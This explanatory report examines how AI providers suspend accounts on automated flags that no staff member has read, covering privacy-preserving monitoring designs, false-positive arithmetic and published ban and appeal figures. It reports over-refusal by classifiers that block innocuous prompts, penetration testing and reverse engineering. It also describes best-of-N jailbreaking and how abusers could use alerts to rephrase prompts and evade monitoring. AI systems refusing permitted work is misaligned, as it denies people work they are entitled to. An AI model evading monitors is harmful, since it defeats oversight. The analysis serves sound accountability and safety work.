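# Fair appeals when an AI provider suspends an account on evidence no person has read

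## Account bans based on conversations no person has read

AI providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can suspend an account when they conclude that its user has broken their rules. A suspension cuts off access to the model temporarily or permanently, and the user may be anyone from an individual subscriber to a bank or hospital. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own figures. Reading the conversations behind that many bans would take an enormous staff, so providers leave much of the first judgement to software.

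The software is a classifier, a model that sorts content or behaviour into categories such as "cyber abuse" or "permitted". It typically gives each category a score and raises a flag when a score exceeds a threshold. A flag means that an account or conversation probably breaks a rule. Some flags will inevitably be false positives, meaning that the account broke no rule.

Providers suspend accounts for various reasons, only some of which concern what the user typed. On its help page, Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as one ground for a ban, alongside breaches of the terms of service and accounts opened from places it does not serve. OpenAI also suspends accounts that appear to have been stolen and accounts whose owners fail an identity check. A user can answer many of these charges with a passport or a billing record. A charge of misusing the model is harder to answer,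 because whether it is true depends on what the conversations contain.

To appeal a ban at Anthropic, a user logs in and fills out a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Replies are slower than normal, according to its help page. OpenAI asks for the account's identifiers and "any relevant context or details regarding your usage", plus dates and card details if the user suspects a break-in. Under both procedures, the user has to give an explanation first, quite possibly without knowing what needs explaining.

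### What a suspension costs

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a company whose staff of about 60 used Claude in their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice referred only vaguely to a breach of the usage policy, and that a Google Form was the only point of contact. NDTV reported that Belo's Patricio Molina wrote that the firm had no idea which policy it had breached, and that staff had lost Claude, their integrations and their conversation histories. Access was restored after 15 hours, and the only explanation to emerge was that the suspension was a false positive.

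A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article reasonably doubted that explanation, suggesting that one of the 60 employees might have asked the model something shady, for a novel or as a joke. Managers do not necessarily know what their organisation's account contains, so a manager who sincerely protests the firm's innocence may be wrong. Collective suspensions can also confuse the people affected. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unconfirmed forum post by alpinisme, describes about 70 people at an agricultural technology company waking up to suspension emails. Each email looked like a personal ban, so the poster first searched their own recent activity for a cause.

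How much a suspension harms someone depends on what else they use the account for. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, describes a developer whose Google account the company disabled on 28 November 2026 while he was trying to pass an identity check for its coding tool. Google said the suspension was a mistake. It blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts and said AI use had nothing to do with it, so the case is not evidence about misuse classifiers. It does show that a suspension can take away more than the coding tool a developer would lose with a Claude account, because a Google account can also hold a person's email, photos and the means of resetting passwords on other services.

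The developer got his account back within a day, but his post had millions of views and he had a direct contact at Google DeepMind. As Sharma notes, most people in his position have only the appeal form. Belo's complaint had also spread widely before Anthropic restored its access, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the publicity mattered. Cases like these are decent evidence of the harm a suspension does, but they come to light because someone complained publicly, so they are poor evidence of how often providers wrongly suspend accounts or how quickly they usually correct the mistake.

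### Content that staff did not read, and content that they cannot read

Unseen evidence is material that a provider acts on although none of its staff has read it. Sometimes the staff could have read it but did not. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days from its API, which connects customers' own software to the model. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic also keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models. No employee can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

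That policy allows a person to read flagged conversations but does not guarantee that anyone will do so before a suspension. If the user appeals, the straightforward remedy is for a reviewer to read the record. There should be time for that, since Anthropic keeps flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

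In other cases, the provider's staff cannot read the content, by design. Many business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced systems that keep a record in customer-held storage, meaning on systems or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated checks run over the record and give OpenAI "a narrowly defined safety signal", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The signal consists of the alert's category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). If a customer appeals, OpenAI's reviewers cannot read the record unless the customer chooses to share it.

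There are a few exceptions to the rule that staff cannot read customers' conversations. Staff review images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's arrangement, because the law requires providers to report them. OpenAI also offers a variant that stores encrypted content on its own servers, where people do not access it "unless required by applicable law". It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models from a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, after which its staff may read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI must give written notice in advance, so this power would probably not let staff read the record behind an existing flag.

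Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* accepts that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Anthropic's customers wanted that person to be one of their own, since many of them work under rules about who may see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports. The flags therefore go to the customer, who must now find the staff to deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This works well enough when the customer is looking for a stolen password or a rogue employee, but much less well when the provider suspects the customer itself, because the only people who can clear the flag work for that customer.

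### The security firm and the hospital

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to do penetration testing, which means attacking the hospital's network and reporting the weak points. The firm uses an AI model for the work and keeps the conversation records in its own storage. On Monday, one of its testers asks the model about a weakness in the hospital's software. On Thursday, in a separate conversation, the tester asks how to keep remote access to a machine and which security tools would detect it. A classifier links the two conversations and flags them. The provider receives four words, "cyber abuse, high severity", and suspends the firm's account.

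The flag is plausible. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives a nearly identical example of the kind of pattern OpenAI's new system looks for, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Attackers ask these questions, but so do people a hospital hires to simulate attacks. OpenAI mentions bad actors who "disguise threats as routine research", so an innocent-looking explanation cannot settle the matter alone.

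The firm could clear itself by showing its records, but they contain other people's confidential information. The tester reached a patient database, and patients' names and diagnoses ended up in the prompts. The records also contain the hospital's confidential documents, including a network map and a list of unrepaired security holes that would help a real attacker.

In the example, the hospital agreed to everything, so the flag is a false positive, but the provider cannot know that. It would have received the same four words if the tester had strayed onto a network outside the contract, a criminal had stolen the firm's password, or a gang were posing as a security firm. The example follows OpenAI's design, in which the provider uses the signal to decide whether to act. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, and does not explain in its announcement when it would itself suspend an account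 because of one.

| | The security firm (user) | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the conversations contain | Knows | Does not know |
| Whether the hospital agreed to the test | Knows | Does not know |
| Which rule the provider applied | Knows only what the notice tells it | Knows |
| The safety signal | May receive a fuller alert | Knows the category and severity |
| Why the classifier fired | Does not know | Does not know |

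In the unusual case in the bottom row, the firm can reread every conversation, but it cannot see the scores or the threshold, or test how the classifier reacts to slightly different wording. The provider's engineers can examine the classifier but not the text that triggered it. OpenAI plans to give customers "full alerts" while seeing only the category and severity itself, so a suspended firm may know more about the flag than OpenAI does. Even a full alert may not explain the classifier's decision, because the score is calculated from the whole text and doesn't come with the list of reasons an investigator would write down.

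Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the advisory firm Greyhound Research, says that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, according to CBINEWS's Chinese trade report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia thinks that such a system is entirely feasible and that the difficulty lies in verification. Someone has to do that verification when a customer appeals.

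Account bans based on unread conversations differ from the cases in which courts have long dealt with evidence that one side may not see, most of which concern national security. In those cases the state knows the evidence and the accused does not. The judge also reads it, and in some countries so does a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded party. In the hospital example, the accused firm holds the evidence, the provider has never seen it, and no one acts as judge. A state keeps evidence secret to protect its own sources and methods and could choose to disclose it, but the firm's records are secret to protect the patients and the hospital, who have no part in the dispute and whose confidences the firm cannot simply give away.

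### What each side would have to disclose

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, lists appeals among the difficulties of these designs, along with trust boundaries, incidents and software updates. An appeal that got at the truth would seem to need disclosures from both sides. The user would show the content of the conversations, or enough of it to prove that the work was legitimate. The provider would state the rule, the conduct it suspects, and roughly when that conduct took place.

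The firm has obvious reasons to resist. It chose customer-held storage so that no outsider would read these records, and it may have promised the hospital this in its contract. Bringing in another company to handle client data is a burden even in ordinary times. Customers have told Anthropic that they then have to notify all their own customers and amend contracts. Some businesses object to a provider merely keeping the data. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of one Claude model in June 2026 while its lawyers studied the 30-day retention rule. The firm may also worry that a reviewer would find an unrelated breach of the rules, which weeks of records from a team of testers could well contain.

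The provider's main reason for not explaining a ban is that an explanation would help attackers as well as honest users. Anthropic describes a technique called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Knowing which variation was flagged, and why, would help such an attacker. This is a much stronger reason to withhold the details of what triggers a classifier than to withhold the name of the rule. In the hospital example, the provider also has little to explain because it knows very little. It could name the rule, repeat the four words and perhaps add a date.

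Each disclosure also depends on the other. The firm cannot tell which conversations to show, or how much of the patient data it could safely black out, until it learns what the provider suspects. The provider cannot describe the suspect conduct until it has seen some of the conversations, and if the firm chooses which ones to send, the provider cannot know what the rest contain. In OpenAI's system, the encrypted records in the customer's storage expire after 30 days, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. If the two sides argue for longer than that over who discloses first, the firm may no longer have the evidence that would clear it, unless it kept a copy.

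## How providers detect abuse in conversations their staff cannot read

The arrangement that the hospital's security firm uses is easiest to understand as a change to the way providers police an ordinary account.

### From a prompt to a suspension in an ordinary account

When someone with a personal Claude account uploads a photograph, Anthropic computes its hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and compares it with databases of hashes of known child sexual abuse material, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Hash matching recognises only images that somebody has already identified. A provider needs a classifier to catch new ones, and OpenAI runs one on the images and files that customers submit through its API.

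Other classifiers process the text of the conversation. At Anthropic, these are Claude models that the company has either given written instructions for the task or specially trained. Several can run at once during the conversation, each checking for a particular kind of harm.

Suspension is only one possible result. The model may decline to answer, since Anthropic trains it to refuse harmful requests. A provider can also hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent parts of ChatGPT conversations showing signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. Suspensions for misuse tend to come from monitoring, which gathers information about an account over time, rather than from blocking, which stops a particular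 reply.

To detect a pattern of abuse across requests, the provider must keep records. OpenAI's standard logs store classifier outputs alongside the prompts and responses, so software can count an account's flags and compare requests made days apart. Anthropic gives espionage by governments and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. An employee may then read the flagged conversations, or the provider may act on the flags alone. Anthropic's transparency report confirms that the company acts against whole accounts and also takes reports from users, but the report's overview doesn't give the number of flags that leads to a ban or explain whether a person must confirm them.

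### Why zero data retention weakened this, and the June rule

Before August 2026, the safety systems that worked with zero data retention evaluated each interaction individually, as OpenAI explains, and the provider then discarded the text. An attacker could therefore spread a job over many requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, each request looks like ordinary research when read separately, and only the combination suggests an attack.

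From 9 June 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by requiring 30 days' data retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model with extra safeguards), and later models of similar ability. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. An organisation could turn on retention for one workspace without changing its others. If it used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud respectively.

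Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because it tests AI models on private puzzles and did not want to expose them. In a risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that customers accustomed to zero data retention would dislike the rule. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a way to look for patterns while keeping zero data retention, and the next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule.

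### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, is for approved business and API customers and does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, The Next Web reports. OpenAI began introducing it in phases on 22 September 2026, according to Convective.

In the hospital example, the tester's question about a software weakness reaches OpenAI on Monday. The model answers it, and automated checks run on the exchange as before. If a safety classifier flags the exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the security firm's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The firm must set up that storage to keep the record for at least 30 days. According to Convective, OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the storage location, but no copy.

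On Thursday the tester asks about remote access, and the same thing happens. Automated review can now examine the two exchanges together. When the review identifies a risk, the firm receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its four words. The firm can then investigate in its own systems and, if it appeals, choose whether to share anything with OpenAI.

Because the system saves only the exchanges that a classifier refers or a rule samples, the record available for an appeal isn't a full history of the account. It may well contain both suspicious questions but nothing from Tuesday, when the tester pasted in the hospital's written permission and asked the model to summarise its limits. A firm that expects to have to defend itself would be wise to keep complete logs of its own, but that conflicts with its aim if it chose zero data retention to have fewer copies of patients' records.

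Who controls the keys depends on the customer's setup. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record when customer-managed keys are on, which implies that a customer can leave them off. For the version that stores content on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI says that the customer controls the keys and that its staff have no copy of them.

OpenAI knows more about a customer than the four words in the signal. Its documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. Zero data retention keeps prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs, but OpenAI doesn't promise the same for everything it derives from them, such as classifier outputs. A reviewer handling the security firm's appeal could probably see how long the account had existed, who paid for it and whether its use had suddenly changed.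 That might help the reviewer distinguish an established firm from a gang with a two-week-old account, but it could not show whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

### The retention arrangements OpenAI can apply

When OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, it can substitute either Private Retention or Safety Retention.

| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's system keeps content for monitoring | Whether OpenAI staff may read it |
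|---|---|---|
| Standard API logs | OpenAI's servers, normally for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Only if the customer shares it |
| Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, for content that classifiers flag | Yes |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", therefore gives the customer less control than customer-held storage does, although staff ordinarily read nothing in either case. The legal exception matters in practice. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never held their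 data. It could not say the same of customers under Private Retention, although a court would gain little from an encrypted file if only the customer had the key. OpenAI's short description of this arrangement in its documentation does not specify who holds the keys.

OpenAI reserves Safety Retention, the arrangement that lets its staff read flagged content, for severe risks. Organisations that have signed OpenAI's agreement on health data can continue to process patients' records under either Private Retention or Safety Retention, so medical information in a conversation does not automatically prevent OpenAI staff from reviewing it.

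This gives OpenAI an option short of a ban. If it receives a worrying but ambiguous signal about the security firm, it could give notice, move the firm to Safety Retention and read whatever the classifiers flag from then on. That would be a serious intrusion for a company with confidential clients, and a real attacker would presumably behave well or leave once the notice arrived. But the firm could keep working, and an honest firm might prefer this to losing access. OpenAI's documentation describes Safety Retention as a way to investigate risks and does not connect it with appeals.

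The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies under all of these arrangements, but it covers only the image and doesn't let OpenAI staff read the rest of the customer's conversations. A person therefore checks the evidence for one of the most serious accusations a provider can make, but may not check the evidence for an accusation of cyber abuse under the same contract.

Zero data retention also does not cover some API features, including file storage, fine-tuning and batch processing, whether or not OpenAI suspects abuse. These features may store the data they need to function, so a customer with zero data retention who uses them may still leave readable material with OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation does not describe using that material to check a flag.

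### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. The system keeps the 30-day record but lets customers hold it in their own storage. Software examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse. Anthropic's examples include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked customer credentials.

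Customers must opt in separately to customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. An organisation could evidently keep the record in its own cloud account without choosing fully automated review, so a business's use of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not show that Anthropic employees never read its conversations.

The biggest difference from OpenAI's design is that the customer's own staff handle the flag. In the hospital example, the security firm's compliance officer would open the alert, ask the tester about it, check the contract with the hospital and close the case within the hour. The provider would not need to suspend the account, and the hospital's secrets would not be passed on.

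If the firm were a front for a gang, though, the gang could learn from the alert which of its conversations the software had flagged, then rephrase them and try again, much as in best-of-N jailbreaking. OpenAI's design has the same weakness because it also sends customers full alerts, but OpenAI receives a signal of its own and can cut the customer off.

Anthropic's announcement does not explain the company's grounds for suspension or make clear whether it receives a copy of the flag. If it does not, it would have to rely on other evidence, such as results from the classifiers that run during a conversation, the account's payment details or a complaint from a victim. A person may apparently look at the content in some agreed circumstances. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American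 banks. He said that eight of its members had worked out with Anthropic "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security. The announcement repeats the phrase but does not list the conditions.

It is also unclear who runs the software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". But in a testimonial in the announcement, a customer, apparently the bank Wells Fargo, says that it keeps custody of the data while "Anthropic operates the detection". Both descriptions may be accurate if Anthropic runs its own program inside the customer's cloud account. This matters in a dispute because somebody has to be able to show which version of the classifier produced the flag and what it processed.

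Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available "later this fall", and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, with no guarantee of access for those who apply. In the meantime, Anthropic gives eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For those customers, it has therefore given up for some months the 30-day record it called necessary in June. Perhaps it judged that large, well-known businesses pose little risk of deliberate misuse, or perhaps it needed to keep them as customers while OpenAI was offering them zero data retention.

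### What a secure enclave can prove

Software must decrypt encrypted conversations somewhere to look for patterns in them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company whose employees cannot see the data may still have systems that can. A provider that can write a program to scan the text and return two labels could also write one that copies the text to an engineer's laptop. A policy forbids this, and access controls make it harder, but the customer has to take both on trust.

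A secure enclave is hardware that processes data while preventing the machine's operator from reading it. It also lets the customer check which program is running, through a process called remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the program inside it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's system verifies the signature, then compares the hash with that of a program that the customer, or an auditor the customer trusts, has already examined. If the two match, the customer's system releases the key that decrypts the conversations. If the provider has substituted a program that leaks the text, the hashes will differ and the customer's system will not release the key.

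Tetali argues that such techniques can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and give firmer and more auditable guarantees than a policy does. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for using the same technology to protect users' data, the model, or both. Protecting both would be valuable here because the provider wants to hide its classifier from customers who might learn to evade it, and the customer wants to hide its conversations from the provider. An enclave could run the classifier on the conversations without revealing either.

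*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring systems among the things users must still trust when a provider uses enclaves. The monitoring matters most to a suspended user. Attestation can show that a particular classifier processed the conversations and that no employee read them, but not that the classifier was right about the penetration tester. It would still help an appeal by establishing exactly which version of the classifier raised the flag, so that somebody could run that version again or test it on similar material. The provider would have to keep old versions for this, since every update to the classifier produces a new hash.

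Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions enclaves in announcing its system. OpenAI may well use them, since Tetali's team there works on this kind of infrastructure, but the announcement alone is not enough to conclude that the hardware enforces the promise.

### Meta's Incognito Chat and enforcement against consumers

Meta's Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to the company's AI assistant, is a harder case because individuals, unlike most businesses, don't have someone whose job is to deal with alerts. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists Meta, Apple and Google as companies that already run AI models on infrastructure meant to keep conversations private from the host.

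Meta can still enforce some rules under a private design of this kind. It can train the model to refuse, and a classifier running next to the model could block an answer or end the chat. Neither requires any information about the conversation to leave the protected hardware. But the system that manages accounts is outside that hardware, so to suspend an account it would need at least a signal that this person had broken a rule.

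If Meta allowed such a signal out, it would be in much the same position as OpenAI with its four words, except that no customer would have the record. If the chat also disappeared when the user closed it, neither side could produce it on appeal, and the user could do little more than describe from memory what they had typed. If Meta allowed no signal out, it could not suspend anyone over the content of a private chat, whether an innocent user or a persistent abuser. It would have to rely on what it can see from outside, such as request volume or signs that one person has opened hundreds of accounts.

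For most consumer uses, blocking within the chat seems the better choice, because a false positive then deprives the user of an answer rather than an account. However, the provider misses attacks spread over many chats. That problem led OpenAI and Anthropic to build their systems for businesses, whose most capable tools can do more damage.

### Missing criteria and error rates

In August 2026, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had disclosed its criteria for judging something a cyberattack or unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since explained more of the engineering, and its documentation refers readers to a technical white paper. But neither its announcement nor its documentation page on data controls gives the severity at which it suspends a customer, or an error rate for the classifiers that compare conversations.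 Anthropic's announcement gives no error rate either.

Providers can publish this kind of information. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It has sections on precision (the share of flags that are correct) in live use, performance across demographic groups, and known limitations. The security firm would most like to know the precision for "cyber abuse, high severity".

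Precision is harder to measure when the provider cannot read the conversations. Someone has to look at a sample of flagged cases and decide which broke a rule. OpenAI can do this with images, because it keeps the flagged ones for manual review. Under Private Safety Processing, its staff see only the flagged conversations that customers volunteer, and customers with something to hide will not volunteer theirs. OpenAI could test the classifier on invented conversations, or on those of customers whose logs it can read, but neither set necessarily resembles the conversations of the banks, hospitals and security firms that the system serves. Those customers could check their own alerts and report how many were wrong, but neither company's announcement asks them to.

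## How often automated flags are wrong

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false flags, because abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive accounts and flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It therefore raises 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. If the provider suspended every flagged account, about 91% of the suspensions would be wrong.

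That 9% is the classifier's precision, which depends on the prevalence of abuse *p*, the detection rate *d* (the share of abusive accounts that the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of honest accounts that it flags):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

With *p* at 0.0001 and *d* at 0.95, as in the example, almost everything depends on *f*.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
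|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Catching more of the abusive accounts hardly makes flags more reliable. If a classifier caught all 100 abusive accounts among about a million honest ones, but still flagged 0.1% of the honest accounts, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The false-positive rate differs between groups of users, and it is probably much higher for the hospital's security firm than for most. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts that do penetration testing belong to criminals, which makes abuse a hundred times more common than in the first example. If the classifier catches 95 of the criminals but also flags 20% of the honest testers, because their work looks like an attack, it raises 1,980 false flags, and fewer than 5% of all its flags are correct.

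The 20% is invented, but honest testers do have reason to expect some of their requests to be blocked. In its guide to the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists penetration testing among the activities it expects to block, and explains that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authority. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests it would prefer to allow, as a "safety margin", and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. That is defensible for blocking, but if a provider counted the same blocks towards a suspension, it would be punishing people for errors it had knowingly accepted. Anthropic doesn't state in the guide whether blocked requests count towards a ban.

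### Why several flags may be little better than one

A provider might wait for several flags before suspending anyone. OpenAI tells developers it may temporarily revoke access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity "exceeds defined thresholds". If an organisation does not include an identifier for each end user in its requests, the whole organisation may lose access.

How much a second flag adds depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent. In the first example, the classifier flagged 95 abusive and 1,000 honest accounts. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 90 of the abusive accounts again but only one of the honest ones, so 99% of the accounts with two flags would be abusive. But if something about the honest users' ordinary work set the classifier off, so that it flagged half of them again, 500 honest accounts would have two flags and only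 15% of the accounts with two flags would be abusive.

Real classifiers seem to repeat the same errors. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable 5's classifier switched his account to another model on the first turn of "essentially every session". Inputs like "Hello" were enough to trigger it. Fifty such flags would be hardly stronger evidence against a user than one.

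The same mistake can affect many people who do similar work. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI suspended a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been reverse engineering a Samsung television, working out how its software operates without the original code. OpenAI restored the account on 3 November and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. Koebler (2026) recounts in *Reverse Engineer Anything* that other people reported warnings and restrictions after using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries".

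A second classifier may not correct the first one's errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, both trained on human feedback, labelled too much text as abusive across several datasets and wordings of the instructions. Those models are old, but Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, and classifiers built from the same model may well share its biases. A complaint from the owner of an attacked network would be much stronger evidence than more flags, because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the user's prompts.

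### The error rates that providers have published

Few published numbers can go into the formula. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an Anthropic system designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system ran on real traffic in "shadow" mode, which doesn't affect users, and flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

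This flag rate counts correct and false flags together. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%, but the flags could be nearly all correct or nearly all false. The rate is also per exchange, while a ban applies to an account. If flags were distributed at random, a user with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of receiving at least one. In practice, some users would receive dozens and most would receive none.

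Less evidence is available for Fable 5. A figure of five percent circulated for how often its safeguards trigger, but The Register could not establish whether the false-positive rate was higher or lower. Anthropic did not immediately answer The Register's request for numbers. In a summary of its tests of the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but gives no figure.

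Outsiders can roughly measure how often the blocking classifiers are wrong. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 gave the model harmless multiple-choice exam questions and counted every refusal as a false positive. seconds0 warns that the rates are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Results also vary greatly by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A biologist and a novelist could therefore face very different error rates from the same classifier. None of these tests measures how often Anthropic wrongly bans users.

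A published false-positive rate means little unless the provider also defines what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The detector could allow an item, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as flags, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 11.7%. If only denials count, it caught 0.8% of attacks in the same run and had a false-positive rate of 1.5%, so it was more likely to deny a harmless item than an attack. It sent 68.5% of all traffic to the reviewer. A provider that published only the 1.5% would be accurate but would not give readers enough information to judge the system.

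### What Anthropic's ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for bans, appeals and overturned bans every half-year. The percentages below follow from its rounded totals.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
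| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold, but reversals rose almost twenty-five-fold. Anthropic's systems may have become less accurate as it banned more people, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the new bans may have been of a type that users can more easily disprove. Some appeals filed in June were probably still undecided at the end of the month, which would make the overturn rate among decided appeals higher than 10.6%.

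Anthropic's latest ban totals combine different kinds of cases, such as a user whom a classifier suspects of writing malware and one who logged in from an unsupported country. In February and August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The company may have widened the count or only described it better.

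Overturn rates could differ widely between kinds of ban. Suppose that 80,000 of the 398,000 appeals concerned location, and that Anthropic overturned the ban in half of those after looking at billing records. Suppose also that the other 318,000 concerned content, and that it overturned the ban in 2,000 of them. The totals would match those Anthropic published, but a user accused of misuse would have had less than a 1% chance of success.

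About 96.5% of banned users did not appeal, if each appeal concerned a different account. If all banned users resembled those who appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months, rather than the 42,000 it acknowledged by reversing its decision. But users who appeal probably differ from those who don't. Someone who opens 500 accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal 500 bans. The Register estimated in June 2026 that Claude had 18 to 30 million users, so 11.4 million bans would equal 38% to 63% of that number. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that many of the banned accounts were opened in bulk rather than by ordinary users, which would make 1.2 million much too high.

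However, 42,000 is probably too low, because honest users may give up or buy a subscription elsewhere instead of appealing. An unsuccessful appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was right. If the hospital's security firm appeals and the reviewer sees only "cyber abuse, high severity", the reviewer can do little except confirm that the flag exists. The provider would then record a rejected appeal, and the mistake would lower its overturn rate. Providers that show reviewers less evidence may therefore publish figures that make their flags look more accurate.

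Reviewers outside the AI industry already face this difficulty. The Appeals Centre, a European body that independently reviews platforms' decisions, needs the content to check whether a suspension was justified. But platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply it in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

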